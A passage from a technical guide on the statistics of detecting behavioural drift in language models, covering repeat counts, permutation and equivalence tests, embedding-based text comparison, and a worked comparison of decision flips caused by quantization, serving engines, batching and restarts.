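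In general, the smallest possible *p*-value with $K$ repeats of each configuration is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose $K$ runs from $2K$:

| Repeats per configuration | Smallest possible two-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.002 |

With five repeats per side, a difference is significant only if the two refusal counts differ by at least four, as in five against one. The test detects a fall in refusal probability from 0.9 to 0.1, almost a complete reversal, only about 74% of the time, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 about 4% of the time. It will miss most real drift, so a result of "no significant difference" is very weak evidence that there was no drift.

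*The Dice Roll Method* found much the same with counts instead of yes-or-no outcomes. It simulated audits of how many brands a model names in its answer to one prompt, with 20,000 experiments per condition. It measured drift by Cliff's delta, the probability that a random answer under one condition names more brands than a random answer under the other, minus the probability that it names fewer. For a yes-or-no outcome, Cliff's delta is the difference between the two conditions' probabilities of a yes. With five runs of each condition, a standard rank test detected a delta of 0.474, conventionally a large effect, only 15 to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs per condition. Reaching the same detection rate took 30 or more runs for a delta of 0.33, and more than 40, the largest number simulated, for a delta of 0.147.

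### Behaviours that have not appeared

Some of the most important behaviours never appear in testing. If a behaviour has probability $p$ in each run, the chance that it never appears in $K$ independent runs is $(1-p)^K$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit of about $3/K$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 runs without a harmful reply, we can say with 95% confidence that the probability of one is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 such runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

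If neither configuration produces a rare behaviour in 100 runs, its probability could still have risen from zero to nearly 3%. With 100 runs of each, a behaviour that never occurs under one configuration must occur at least six times under the other for Fisher's test to give a *p*-value below 0.05. A previously impossible behaviour would need a probability of about 8% to have an 80% chance of occurring that often.

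Pooling cases helps estimate the average probability of a harmful reply, but not the probability for the worst case. Suppose 200 cases are run five times each with no harmful replies. The 1,000 clean runs put the average probability over those cases below 0.3%, but each case has only five clean runs, which are compatible with a probability as high as 45%. An operator who worries about one request needs to use most of the repeats on that request.

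The limit holds only for independent draws, so cached copies and identical greedy repeats do not count towards $K$.

### Why published advice ranges from two repeats to more than fifty

Published numbers of repeats differ so widely partly because they answer different questions:

| Work | Purpose of the repeats | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *The Dice Roll Method* | Telling 250 different questions apart | 1 to 2 |
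| *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* | Estimating the noise in a pilot | 2 to 3 |
| Larsen | Finding a model's usual label for a harmful prompt | 3 |
| *The Dice Roll Method* | Detecting a large change on one question | 15 to 25 |
| Wang | Reducing noise to the level of the variation between tasks, for two closely related models | 36 |
| *The Dice Roll Method* | Telling five versions of one question apart | 56 |

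The most extreme numbers in the table, one and 56, both come from a reliability coefficient. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between the true averages of different cases and $\sigma^2$ the noise within a case. The reliability of an average over $K$ repeats is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma^2/K}.$$

With $K = 1$, this coefficient is the intraclass correlation. A value near 1 means that differences between the measured averages mostly reflect real differences between cases. A common target is 0.80, which requires $K = 4\sigma^2/\sigma_b^2$ repeats, and a target of 0.90 requires $9\sigma^2/\sigma_b^2$.

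*The Dice Roll Method* applied this to the logarithm of the number of brands that models name. In one data set, three models answered 250 questions five times each. The variance between combinations of model and question was 0.414 and the noise was 0.080, so a single run had a reliability of 0.84. In the other data set, one model answered five versions of a single question about gifts, ten times each. The noise was almost the same, at 0.082, but the variance between versions was only 0.006. The formula gives 56 repeats for this data set, with a 95% interval that starts at 19. The interval has no upper limit because more than a third of the resampled data sets showed no variation between versions, and no number of repeats can reliably rank versions that are equal.

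The recommendations of one run and 56 runs therefore came from nearly identical noise. The gap between them comes entirely from how much the cases vary, which has little to do with detecting drift. A high reliability coefficient can even be misleading when we compare configurations. In the 200-case illustration, suppose the variance between the cases' refusal probabilities is 0.10. Five repeats then give a reliability of 0.81 for each case's refusal rate. To measure each case's *change* equally reliably, we replace $\sigma_b^2$ with $\omega^2 = 0.02$ and $\sigma^2$ with the noise of both configurations, 0.24. The formula then gives $4 \times 0.24/0.02 = 48$ repeats of each configuration. Five repeats are therefore enough to show which requests the model usually refuses, but far too few to show which requests the new configuration has affected.

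The current version of *The Dice Roll Method* also withdraws the fixed numbers that its first version recommended. That version gave a reliability of 0.58 at five runs, 0.74 at ten and 0.81 at 15, and built tiers of advice on them. The figures turned out to match the output of a synthetic data generator, which had replaced the real data in the analysis program. The corrected version recommends a pilot and the formula above instead. In a preregistered check on three independent collections of data, the reliability predicted from a pilot held up in 37 of 39 cells. (The protocol is also part of a commercial product of a company with which the author is affiliated.)

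The formulas also need a $\sigma^2$ that measures only repeat noise, which the residual variance of a statistical model may not do. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 answers about 20 companies. The design crossed eight languages, three providers and 15 prompts, and a program scored the sentiment of every answer. A statistical model divided the variance of the scores between company, language, provider and prompt, and left 69% as a residual. Żatuchin warns that this residual is not a measure of pure repeat noise. Only three of the 15 prompts had repeats, and the residual also contains every interaction that the model omits, such as a provider that treats one company differently in one language.

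The percentages can also mislead planning. When Żatuchin left out the English answers, the residual variance fell by more than half, but its share of the total rose from 69% to 91% because the total fell faster. An earlier version of the work included a table for dividing a budget between repeats and other parts of the design. The corrected version drops it because the calculation extrapolated beyond the three repeated prompts and gave no margin of error. For a sample-size calculation, $\sigma^2$ should come from exact repeats and be on the outcome's scale, not a percentage of a total.

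Stopping once the running average settles is an unreliable way to choose the number of repeats when there are only a few runs. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* used this method with eight models that listed the rules in a prompt, with the number of rules as the outcome. It defined the required number of runs as the point after which the running average stayed close to the average of all the runs. Each combination of model and prompt had only two to five runs. After the last run, the running average is the average of all the runs, so every combination passes by then, however unstable it is. Of the 98 combinations, 48 passed only for this reason.

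The definition of "close" mattered just as much. The documentation described a tolerance of 5% of the average, but the program used 0.05 of a rule. Averages ranged from about 5 to 18 rules, so the program's tolerance required almost exact equality. Under that tolerance, 50 combinations settled before their last run, compared with 80 under the documented one. The data don't show which tolerance is right, so *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* does not recommend any fixed number of reruns. A running average can also stay steady for a while by chance, particularly when the outcome is a count or a yes-or-no decision.

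### From a pilot to a plan

The formulas need estimates of the variances, and the way a team calculates them matters. For a yes-or-no outcome, the noise estimate for one case with an observed rate $\hat p$ over $K$ repeats is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p),$$

and the average over cases estimates $\sigma^2$. Without the factor $K/(K-1)$, a pilot with two repeats would underestimate the noise by half.

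Estimating noise from the scatter of total scores over several runs of the whole set is much less efficient than estimating it from individual questions. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the estimate was about 500 times as large when it was based on totals. But the scatter of the totals includes shifts that affect all the cases in a window together, which calculations within each case miss if all the repeats of a case share a window. A pilot that covers several windows can use the individual cases to estimate $\sigma^2$ and the window averages to estimate $\sigma_w^2$.

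To estimate $\omega^2$, the team needs repeats under both configurations. The variance of the observed case differences is too large, because each difference still contains noise. The correction is to subtract it:

$$\hat\omega^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\text{observed differences}) - \frac{\hat\sigma_A^2 + \hat\sigma_B^2}{K}.$$

In the illustration with five repeats, the uncorrected value would be 0.02 + 0.048 = 0.068, more than three times the true value, and adding cases would not remove the error. Wang tested the correction on MATH500 with five repeats. Without it, the estimate's typical error was still 70% with 2,000 resampled questions.

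A team that has not yet run the new configuration has to guess $\omega^2$. If a tenth of the cases move by 0.4 and the rest don't move, the average drift is 0.04 and $\omega^2$ is $0.1 \times 0.4^2 - 0.04^2$, or about 0.014. Trying several such scenarios shows whether the plan depends heavily on the guess.

Here is the whole procedure for a team with 200 customer requests and a new system prompt:

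1. **Run a pilot.** Choose 50 of the requests at random and run each three times under the old prompt, in different windows. Use the decoding settings, grading rules and concurrency of the real comparison.
2. **Estimate the variances.** Suppose the average within-case variance is 0.12. With a pilot of this size, the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.075 to 0.165 if the noise comes from half of the requests. The number of repeats should allow for that.
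3. **State the smallest drift that matters.** This is a decision about consequences, and the pilot cannot make it. Suppose the team would accept a change of two points in the refusal rate but would want to know about a change of four.
4. **Calculate $K$ and $n$.** For these 200 requests alone, $K = 7.85 \times 0.24/(200 \times 0.04^2)$, which rounds up to six repeats of each configuration. Planning for a variance of 0.165 raises it to nine. If the conclusion has to cover similar requests and $\omega^2$ is 0.02, the team needs 12 repeats even at the lower variance. To detect 2.5 points in that wider population, 200 requests are too few however often they run. The team would need at least 252 with unlimited repeats, or about 850 with five repeats each.
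5. **Fix the stopping rule.** Write down the number of runs, the windows and the treatment of failed requests before comparing the configurations. A team that tests after every fifth of the runs and stops at the first *p*-value below 0.05 will find a false effect about 14% of the time instead of 5%. If it wants one early look, it can use a threshold of 0.025 both then and at the end, which keeps the total risk below 5%.

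It is safer to give every request the planned number of repeats, and then add more under both prompts for the requests that varied in the pilot, than to save runs by repeating only those that varied. A pilot with three repeats can easily miss variation, because a request with a refusal probability of 0.9 gives the same result all three times in 73% of pilots. Requests that really are constant under the old prompt also need repeats under the new one, since a change in them may be the drift the team most needs to find. The analysis should average the runs within each request before averaging across requests, so that the extra runs do not give the unstable requests more weight.

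## Testing whether the configurations differ

Once the planned runs are complete, each case has a set of outcomes under the old configuration and another under the new one. How often an old run and a new run disagree depends on both drift and noise. For a yes-or-no outcome, an exact identity separates the two.

### How much of the disagreement is drift

Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the probabilities of a refusal on one case under the two configurations. As before, a run of A and a run of B disagree with probability $D_{AB} = p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)$, which becomes $D_{AA} = 2p_A(1-p_A)$ for two runs of A and $D_{BB} = 2p_B(1-p_B)$ for two runs of B. Subtracting the average disagreement within the configurations from the disagreement between them leaves

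$$D_{AB} - \tfrac{1}{2}(D_{AA} + D_{BB}) = (p_A - p_B)^2.$$

If a case has two possible outcomes, and configurations A and B produce the first with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, they disagree 50% of the time. Two runs of A disagree 42% of the time and two runs of B 50%, so noise accounts for the average of the two, 46 of the 50 points. The 20-point drift adds only the other four points, which are its square (0.2² = 0.04), so a raw count of flips is a poor measure of drift.

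Repeats provide an unbiased estimate of each part. With $K$ runs on each side, compare every A run with every B run, and every run with every *other* run of its own configuration. Comparing a run with itself would make the noise look too small. In terms of the observed refusal rates, the result is

$$(\hat p_A - \hat p_B)^2 - \frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A) + \hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{K-1}.$$

For a single case this estimate is very rough. If the model refuses in seven runs out of ten under A and five out of ten under B, pairs of runs disagree 50% of the time between the configurations and 51.1% of the time within them, so the estimate is slightly negative. Negative values should stay in an average over many cases, because replacing them with zero would make noise look like drift. When the outcome has more than two categories, the same subtraction gives half the sum of the squared changes in the categories'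 probabilities.

### The average difference

Here is an invented data set with eight requests, each run five times under an old and a new system prompt:

| Case | Refusals, old prompt | Refusals, new prompt | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | +0.8 |
| 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | −0.8 |
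| 7 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | −0.2 |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | +0.6 |
| All | 23 of 40 | 26 of 40 | +0.075 |

The average change is +7.5 points. A bootstrap over cases estimates how much that average might vary with another sample of requests. The program draws eight cases at random from the table with replacement, keeps each case's ten runs together, and averages the changes. Over several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the averages spans about −25 to +38 points.

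If the question concerns only these eight requests, the error comes from the repeats alone. The standard error is then 7.1 points, and the interval runs from −6 to +21. Both intervals include zero.

The bootstrap interval is probably too narrow, because eight cases are too few for a good estimate of how much drift varies between cases. An interval based on the *t* distribution, which allows for this, runs from −33 to +48 points. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test results for 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracies and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate and is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). With 100 questions, it contained one model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times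 as often as it should. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. When two models were compared on the same small set of questions, every non-Bayesian interval they tried fell short too.

For a single proportion, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which never shrinks to zero width. Five refusals in five runs give a Wilson interval from 57% to 100%, while the usual formula gives 100% with no uncertainty. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between the two models' answers. Their main simulations favour this method because they draw the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian intervals assume. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the usual ones. The simulations used one answer per question, but repeating cases cannot make up for having only eight of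 them.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the new prompt makes no difference, the ten runs of a case could equally well have carried the labels "old" and "new" in any other arrangement. The program shuffles the ten labels within each case, recalculates the average change and repeats this, say, 10,000 times. The *p*-value is

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a change at least as large}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}.$$

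The added 1s count the actual arrangement among the possible ones, so the *p*-value can never be zero. In the example, 56% of all possible shuffles give an average change of at least 7.5 points in either direction, so the data show no sign that the average has moved. Cases 1 to 3 contribute nothing to the change because the runs within each case all had the same outcome.

The shuffling must match how the experiment assigned the labels. If every window contained both prompts in random order, the program should shuffle labels only within each window. If each window contained only one prompt, it should shuffle the labels of whole windows. In that case, with three windows for each prompt, the *p*-value cannot fall below 0.10 however many runs each window contains, which is the same limit as for three repeats.

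Even when windows contain both prompts, drift may vary from window to window. To test whether the drift would also appear in other windows, the program swaps the "old" and "new" labels for a whole window at a time. Five windows allow 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 0.0625, and getting a result below 0.05 requires at least six windows.

### Drift that cancels in the average

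Case 5 rose by 80 points and case 6 fell by 80. These changes cancel in the average, but not in the disagreement identity, which squares each case's change. In the table, an old run and a new run of the same case disagree 37.5% of the time, while two runs of the same prompt disagree 20% of the time. The excess, 0.175, estimates the average squared drift. Its square root is 0.42, or 42 points, which describes the change in a typical case much better than the average rise of 7.5 points.

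We can use the same shuffles to test whether this excess could be noise. Only about 0.3% of them produce an excess at least as large as the one in the table, so the *p*-value is 0.003. (Shuffling doesn't change each case's total number of refusals, so the program can just add up the squared changes and get the same *p*-value.) Behaviour on these eight requests has almost certainly changed, although a test of the average detected no change.

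Testing the average change is still useful because it can detect a small shared shift that a test for excess disagreement would probably miss. Suppose 200 cases with refusal probabilities near one half all rise by five percentage points, with five repeats per prompt. The average rise is then 2.2 standard errors from zero, but the expected excess disagreement is only about a quarter of a standard error. A team that wants to detect both shared shifts and changes that cancel in the average can plan both tests, with a significance threshold of 0.025 for each. A significant excess shows that some cases have drifted, but not that their changes cancel, because a shared shift can also produce it.

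### Finding the cases that changed

The overall test cannot identify which cases drifted. Fisher's exact test on each case separately gives *p*-values of 0.048 for cases 5 and 6, 0.21 for case 8 and 1 for the rest. But testing many cases produces false alarms, up to ten on average for 200 unchanged cases at a threshold of 0.05. Exact tests with few repeats produce fewer.

The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues suggest as a default, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For eight cases, that gives 0.00625. With five repeats on each side, the smallest p-value Fisher's test can produce is about 0.008, so even a change from five refusals to none would not be significant. For 200 cases, the threshold is 0.00025, which no result can reach with fewer than eight repeats on each side. So although the example data show that something changed, they are not enough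 to identify any single changed case with confidence.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged cases, rather than the chance of any false alarm. If 20 out of 200 cases have *p*-values of 0.004, it flags all 20, while Bonferroni flags none. Another approach is to use the first data set as a screen, rerun only the suspicious cases, and test them on the new runs alone. With five suspicious cases, the Bonferroni threshold is only 0.01 each, and no extra runs are used on the other cases.

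A hierarchical model estimates the average drift and the drift of each case together. One version is

$$\log\frac{p_{icw}}{1-p_{icw}} = \mu + \alpha_i + x_c(\beta + \delta_i) + \gamma_w,$$

where $x_c$ is 0 for the old configuration and 1 for the new one. As in the sum for a single run, $\alpha_i$ belongs to the case and $\gamma_w$ to the window. The shift common to all cases is $\beta$, and $\delta_i$ is how far case $i$ departs from it. The model treats the $\delta_i$ as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its spread, which measures how much drift varies between cases.

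The model also pulls extreme cases towards the average. In the earlier 200-case illustration, true drift had a variance of 0.02 between cases, and five repeats added noise with a variance of 0.048. A simple version of the calculation then gives an observed change a weight of 0.02/0.068, or 0.29. If the average drift is zero, a case whose refusal rate appeared to fall by 60 points gets an estimated fall of about 18. This helps avoid mistaking noise for drift, but it shrinks real changes too much if most cases have not moved and a few have moved a long way. A model that allows many $\delta_i$ to be exactly zero would suit that pattern better. All such models need dozens of cases and several windows to estimate the spread of $\delta_i$ and $\gamma_w$ well.

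### Comparing free text

None of these tests applies directly when the outcome is a whole text and nobody has reduced it to a decision or score. Rauba and colleagues propose distribution-based perturbation analysis, which extends the comparison of disagreement within and between configurations to texts:

1. Collect $k$ answers to the case under each configuration.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers computed by another model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
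3. Calculate the similarity of every pair of old answers, which shows how much answers vary with nothing changed. Then calculate the similarity of every old answer to every new one. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
4. Measure the gap between these two sets of similarities. The effect size is their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.
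5. Shuffle the labels on the $2k$ answers, repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and calculate the *p*-value as above.

In step 5 the program must shuffle the answers, not the similarities. Ten answers per configuration yield 45 similarities among the old answers and 100 between old and new, but all 145 come from only 20 texts, so one unusual old answer affects 19 similarities. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) presented the first version of the method, which treated the similarities as interchangeable, and the 2025 version corrects this.

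The method can also miss changes because step 3 leaves out the similarities among the *new* answers. Suppose each answer is just yes or no, and the old configuration says yes half the time. Two old answers then disagree half the time, and so do an old and a new answer, whatever the new configuration does. Even if the new configuration said yes every time, the expected effect would be zero. The disagreement identity avoids this by averaging the noise of both configurations, and a text comparison can do the same. Realistic embeddings will rarely balance so exactly, but a case whose answers split between two very different kinds could come close.

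Rauba and colleagues tested the method by adding instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" to a medical question. They used eight roles on nine models and expected the four medical roles to leave the answers much the same. For GPT-4, none of the medical roles produced a significant change, while the comedian and conference reviewer roles did. Of the 72 combinations of role and model, 18 were significant at the 0.05 level, when chance alone would produce about four. At most two of the 18 would pass a Bonferroni correction for all 72.

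The results depend heavily on the embedding. With OpenAI's ada-002, the main embedding in the experiments, three of the eight roles had a significant effect. With each of three other embeddings, all eight did, including the four medical roles. The results also depend on the distance measure in step 4. Two roles had significant changes under Jensen–Shannon divergence, and all eight did under three versions of energy distance. Rauba and colleagues describe the significance decisions as fairly consistent across distance measures, but their figures don't support that for the medical roles.

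The extra detections are probably real. A correct permutation test gives false alarms at the stated rate with any fixed embedding, so it is more likely that some embeddings capture smaller changes than others. "Act as a doctor" probably alters the wording of medical advice slightly. A non-significant result means only that the test found no change in the features the embedding captures. The experimenter should therefore choose the embedding and distance measure before seeing the comparison, and run a pilot to check that they detect a deliberately introduced change of the kind that matters, such as a missing warning.

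Effect sizes cannot be compared across embeddings. The doctor role had an effect size of 0.21 with ada-002, which was not significant, but an effect size of only 0.07 was significant with two of the other embeddings. Even without drift, the divergence between two finite sets of similarities will be above zero, so 0.2 might be mostly noise. Subtracting the average divergence of the shuffled data gives a more meaningful figure.

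### One measured noise floor is not enough

An A/B difference larger than the noise floor from a single A/A comparison is not enough to report drift without these tests. If nothing has changed, both differences are random draws from the same distribution, so the A/B difference will be larger about half the time.

Suppose 20 of 200 cases flip between two runs of the old configuration, and 28 flip between the old and the new one. The flip rate rises from 10% to 14%, but the difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points if the two comparisons are treated as independent, so noise could easily produce the extra four points. Several runs of each configuration and a permutation test would account for the uncertainty in both configurations.

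*Beyond Leaderboards* uses a stricter rule, which requires the difference between two configurations' average scores to exceed the spread of their repeats. The spread is the sum of the two configurations' ranges, where each range is the highest total score minus the lowest. The rule also adds a tiny tolerance for rounding. In one application, an apparent gain of 18.7 points failed because the spread was 20.3.

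A simulation in the same work, with normally distributed scores, shows how the rule behaves as repeats are added. The comparison is with a Welch test, a *t* test that allows the two configurations to have different variances:

| Repeats per configuration | Difference the range rule detects 80% of the time | Difference the Welch test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.65 standard deviations | 3.51 |
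| 5 | 5.78 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 7.17 | 1.32 |

The range rule becomes less sensitive with more repeats. Three normal draws have an average range of 1.7 standard deviations, and ten have an average range of 3.1, because more draws give more chances of an extreme value. The threshold therefore rises as repeats are added, even though the averages become less uncertain. With ten repeats, a true difference of three standard deviations passes the range rule in 0.2% of trials, while the Welch test detects it almost every time.

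False alarms are rare with three repeats (1.2%) and almost absent with five. *Beyond Leaderboards* also allows the rule to be used with two repeats, which the simulation does not cover. Under the same assumptions, the false-alarm rate at two repeats is about 13%, because two scores can easily be close by chance. The rule is therefore too lenient at two repeats and becomes far too strict as the number of repeats grows.

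*Beyond Leaderboards* acknowledges that the rule is conservative and adds a second verdict, "suggestive", for differences that pass only the Welch test. Such a result cannot justify a change of configuration. A team with five or more repeats would do better to use a proper test instead of the rule, especially if it has the outcomes of individual cases, not just the totals. Small differences need caution under any rule, because with five repeats, two replications will show a true difference of half a standard deviation in opposite directions about a third of the time.

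### A significant difference can still be trivial

With enough repeats, a test will detect changes that nobody cares about. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then repeated the question with the name written "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 answers to each question, the estimated probability of a yes was 0.870 for the first and 0.948 for the second. By the formula for a single case, about 210 answers to each would usually be enough to make that gap significant. (One caption gives the second question a further small rewording, so the full stops may not explain the whole gap.)

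The difference is real, but a user would regard the two questions as the same. Acharyya and colleagues therefore replace the usual null hypothesis, that two probabilities are equal, with a *composite null*: the new probability lies somewhere in the range that harmless rewordings produce. The user first lists rewordings that should make no difference. The program samples $m$ of them, collects $r$ answers to each and to the question under test, and calculates

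$$T = \min_j |\hat p_j - \hat p'|,$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the observed rate of yes answers for rewording $j$ and $\hat p'$ is the rate for the question under test. It rejects the null hypothesis only if $T$ exceeds a threshold, so the question has to differ from even its nearest harmless neighbour.

In their experiment, this greatly reduced rejections for the "R.A." version. The test still usually detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist", and with enough answers it detected the smaller change to "geneticist". But the guarantee on false alarms requires many answers. In one example with a budget of five million answers, the procedure split the budget across 26 rewordings with 192,307 answers each. Generating all the answers took about 100 hours on one GPU and cost about $200, for short answers to variants of a single question. The theory also assumes that the rewordings' probabilities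 are spread evenly over their range, but the measured probabilities were not.

A team comparing configurations can use the same idea, though without the formal guarantee. It could write ten harmless rewordings of the old system prompt, run the same cases under each, and measure how much the refusal rate varies. If the rates range from 66% to 74%, a new prompt's rate of 72% could be due to phrasing alone.

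The range of results across harmless rewordings needs care as a yardstick, because adding rewordings can only widen it and make real drift harder to detect. It is also the wrong yardstick for some questions. If harmless rewordings make a model comply with a dangerous request up to 20% of the time under the old configuration, that is a fault, and it doesn't make the same rate acceptable under the new one.

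### Showing that drift is small

A non-significant result is weak evidence that nothing changed, particularly with few repeats. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) therefore relies on an equivalence test, which assumes that drift is *at least* as large as a stated margin and checks whether the data rule that out. The usual method is TOST (two one-sided tests). With a margin of four points, one test checks whether the drift is above −4 and the other whether it is below +4. If both are significant at the 5% level, the data support equivalence within four points. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) notes that this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins.

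Suppose the refusal rate on a fixed list of 200 requests appears to fall by one point. With the noise in the earlier illustration (a within-case variance of 0.12 under each configuration), the conclusion depends on the number of repeats:

| Repeats per configuration | Ordinary *p*-value | 90% interval for the drift | Equivalent within 4 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | −6.7 to +4.7 points | No |
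| 5 | 0.52 | −3.5 to +1.5 points | Yes |
| 20 | 0.20 | −2.3 to +0.3 points | Yes |

None of the three ordinary tests is significant, and the one with the highest *p*-value provides the least evidence of stability. If the 200 requests are treated as a sample from a wider population rather than as the operator's own list, the interval at five repeats runs from just below −4.0 to +2.0, and the equivalence test narrowly fails. The same runs can therefore support equivalence for that list but not for similar requests.

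A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, compared models' accuracy in the two languages on 900 matched pairs of puzzles. An ordinary paired test found a significant difference for four models. None of those differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models compared passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

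The conclusion depends mostly on the margin, so the reasons for choosing it matter. *NOLLI* took its 10-point margin from the tolerance it already used to set puzzle difficulty. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose five points because the gap between its two groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results at three and seven. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose three points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because that is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. Such reasons can suit a benchmark, but a standard deviation doesn't show how much a difference matters in practice. With a five-point margin, for example, a rise in harmful compliance from 1% to 5% would count as no change.

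The interval also has to include every relevant source of error. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used 635 paired results, each from a single greedy run, in an equivalence test with a five-point margin, and warns that its intervals leave out variation in generation. Noise that is independent from case to case widens such an interval because it increases the spread of the paired differences. A shift that affected the whole run would not widen it, and could make different configurations look equivalent or equivalent ones look different.

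Related cases cause a similar problem. *M-GATE* (2026) tested whether models score the same at temperature 0 as at their default temperature, averaging three runs per item at the default. Its pooled translation results count translations of the same English sentence into different languages as independent items, which is described in the paper as a simplification. A bootstrap that resamples English sentences, keeping all the translations of each one together, would avoid this assumption.

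An equivalence test on the average can pass even when individual cases have drifted far in opposite directions. To claim that behaviour stayed the same case by case, the team also needs an upper confidence limit for the excess disagreement. A limit of 0.01 would keep the typical drift, measured as the square root of the average squared change, below 10 percentage points. That still allows one case in 100 to reverse completely, so requests that the model must always refuse need separate limits.

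## A worked comparison: quantized models against restarts, engines and batches

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, usually eight or four instead of 16, so that the model fits in less memory. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest of a small set of values. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) does this in groups of 64 weights that share one scale. At four bits, each weight becomes a whole number from −8 to 7 multiplied by the scale. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the scale is 0.1 and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. At eight bits the steps are much finer, and the same weight becomes about 0.2315.

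These errors shift the logits, so anyone deploying the smaller model needs to know how many of its decisions change. The usual check runs the 16-bit original and the quantized build once each, but it often changes more than the weights. Many weight formats work only with certain serving programs, or engines, so the original may run on Hugging Face's transformers library and the quantized build on vLLM or llama.cpp. The two builds always run on separate server instances and may process requests in batches of different sizes, which changes the rounding. The software may also pick a different kernel depending on which packages are installed. Any of these differences can flip a decision even without quantization.

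### Flips behind an unchanged accuracy

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the practice of counting flips in compressed models. It compared 16-bit chat models with six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about two points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The paper doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another as flips. Including them would raise the figures for multiple-choice questions by another 20 to 40%.

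Gains and losses nearly balance even though a wrong answer can change to another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. Answers with smaller margins are easier to change. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the average margin was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Suppose a model with those rates gets 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right. It loses 30 right answers. Of its 400 wrong answers, 53 change, and about 18 of those would become right by chance. In practice the number is usually higher because the remaining options are not equally likely. The net loss is then at most about 12 answers, although at least 48 have switched between right and wrong.

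One comparison in the same experiments probably changed the engine as well as the quantization. SmoothQuant, an 8-bit scheme, ran on a different engine from the other five schemes. It changed 28.7% of one small model's right answers, while another 8-bit scheme changed 2.8%. If the 16-bit baseline ran on the same engine as the other five schemes, the 28.7% includes the effect of changing engines, and we cannot tell how much of it comes from quantization.

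### Thirteen configurations on the same 2,400 decisions

Blagojevich and Sunderland measured the other sources directly. They used two decision models from Cloudflare, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion), which choose one option from a fixed list, such as whether an agent should call a tool. They took the first 200 questions from each of 12 public tasks and ran all 2,400 under 13 configurations of each model, on a single NVIDIA GB10 device. The table gives the number of decisions that flipped:

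| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit (FP8) | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, transformers to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Engine, transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit (Q8_0) on llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
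| 16-bit to 8-bit (FP8) on vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit (Q4_K_M) on llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit (NVFP4) on vLLM | 139 | 136 |

Blagojevich and Sunderland compared pairs of rows with a bootstrap over the decisions, using the same draws for both rows. On both models, every 4-bit build flipped more decisions than any restart, engine, batch or kernel change. The smallest gap was 2.6 percentage points, between the 27B model's Q4_K_M build and its NVFP4 restart, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 3.5.

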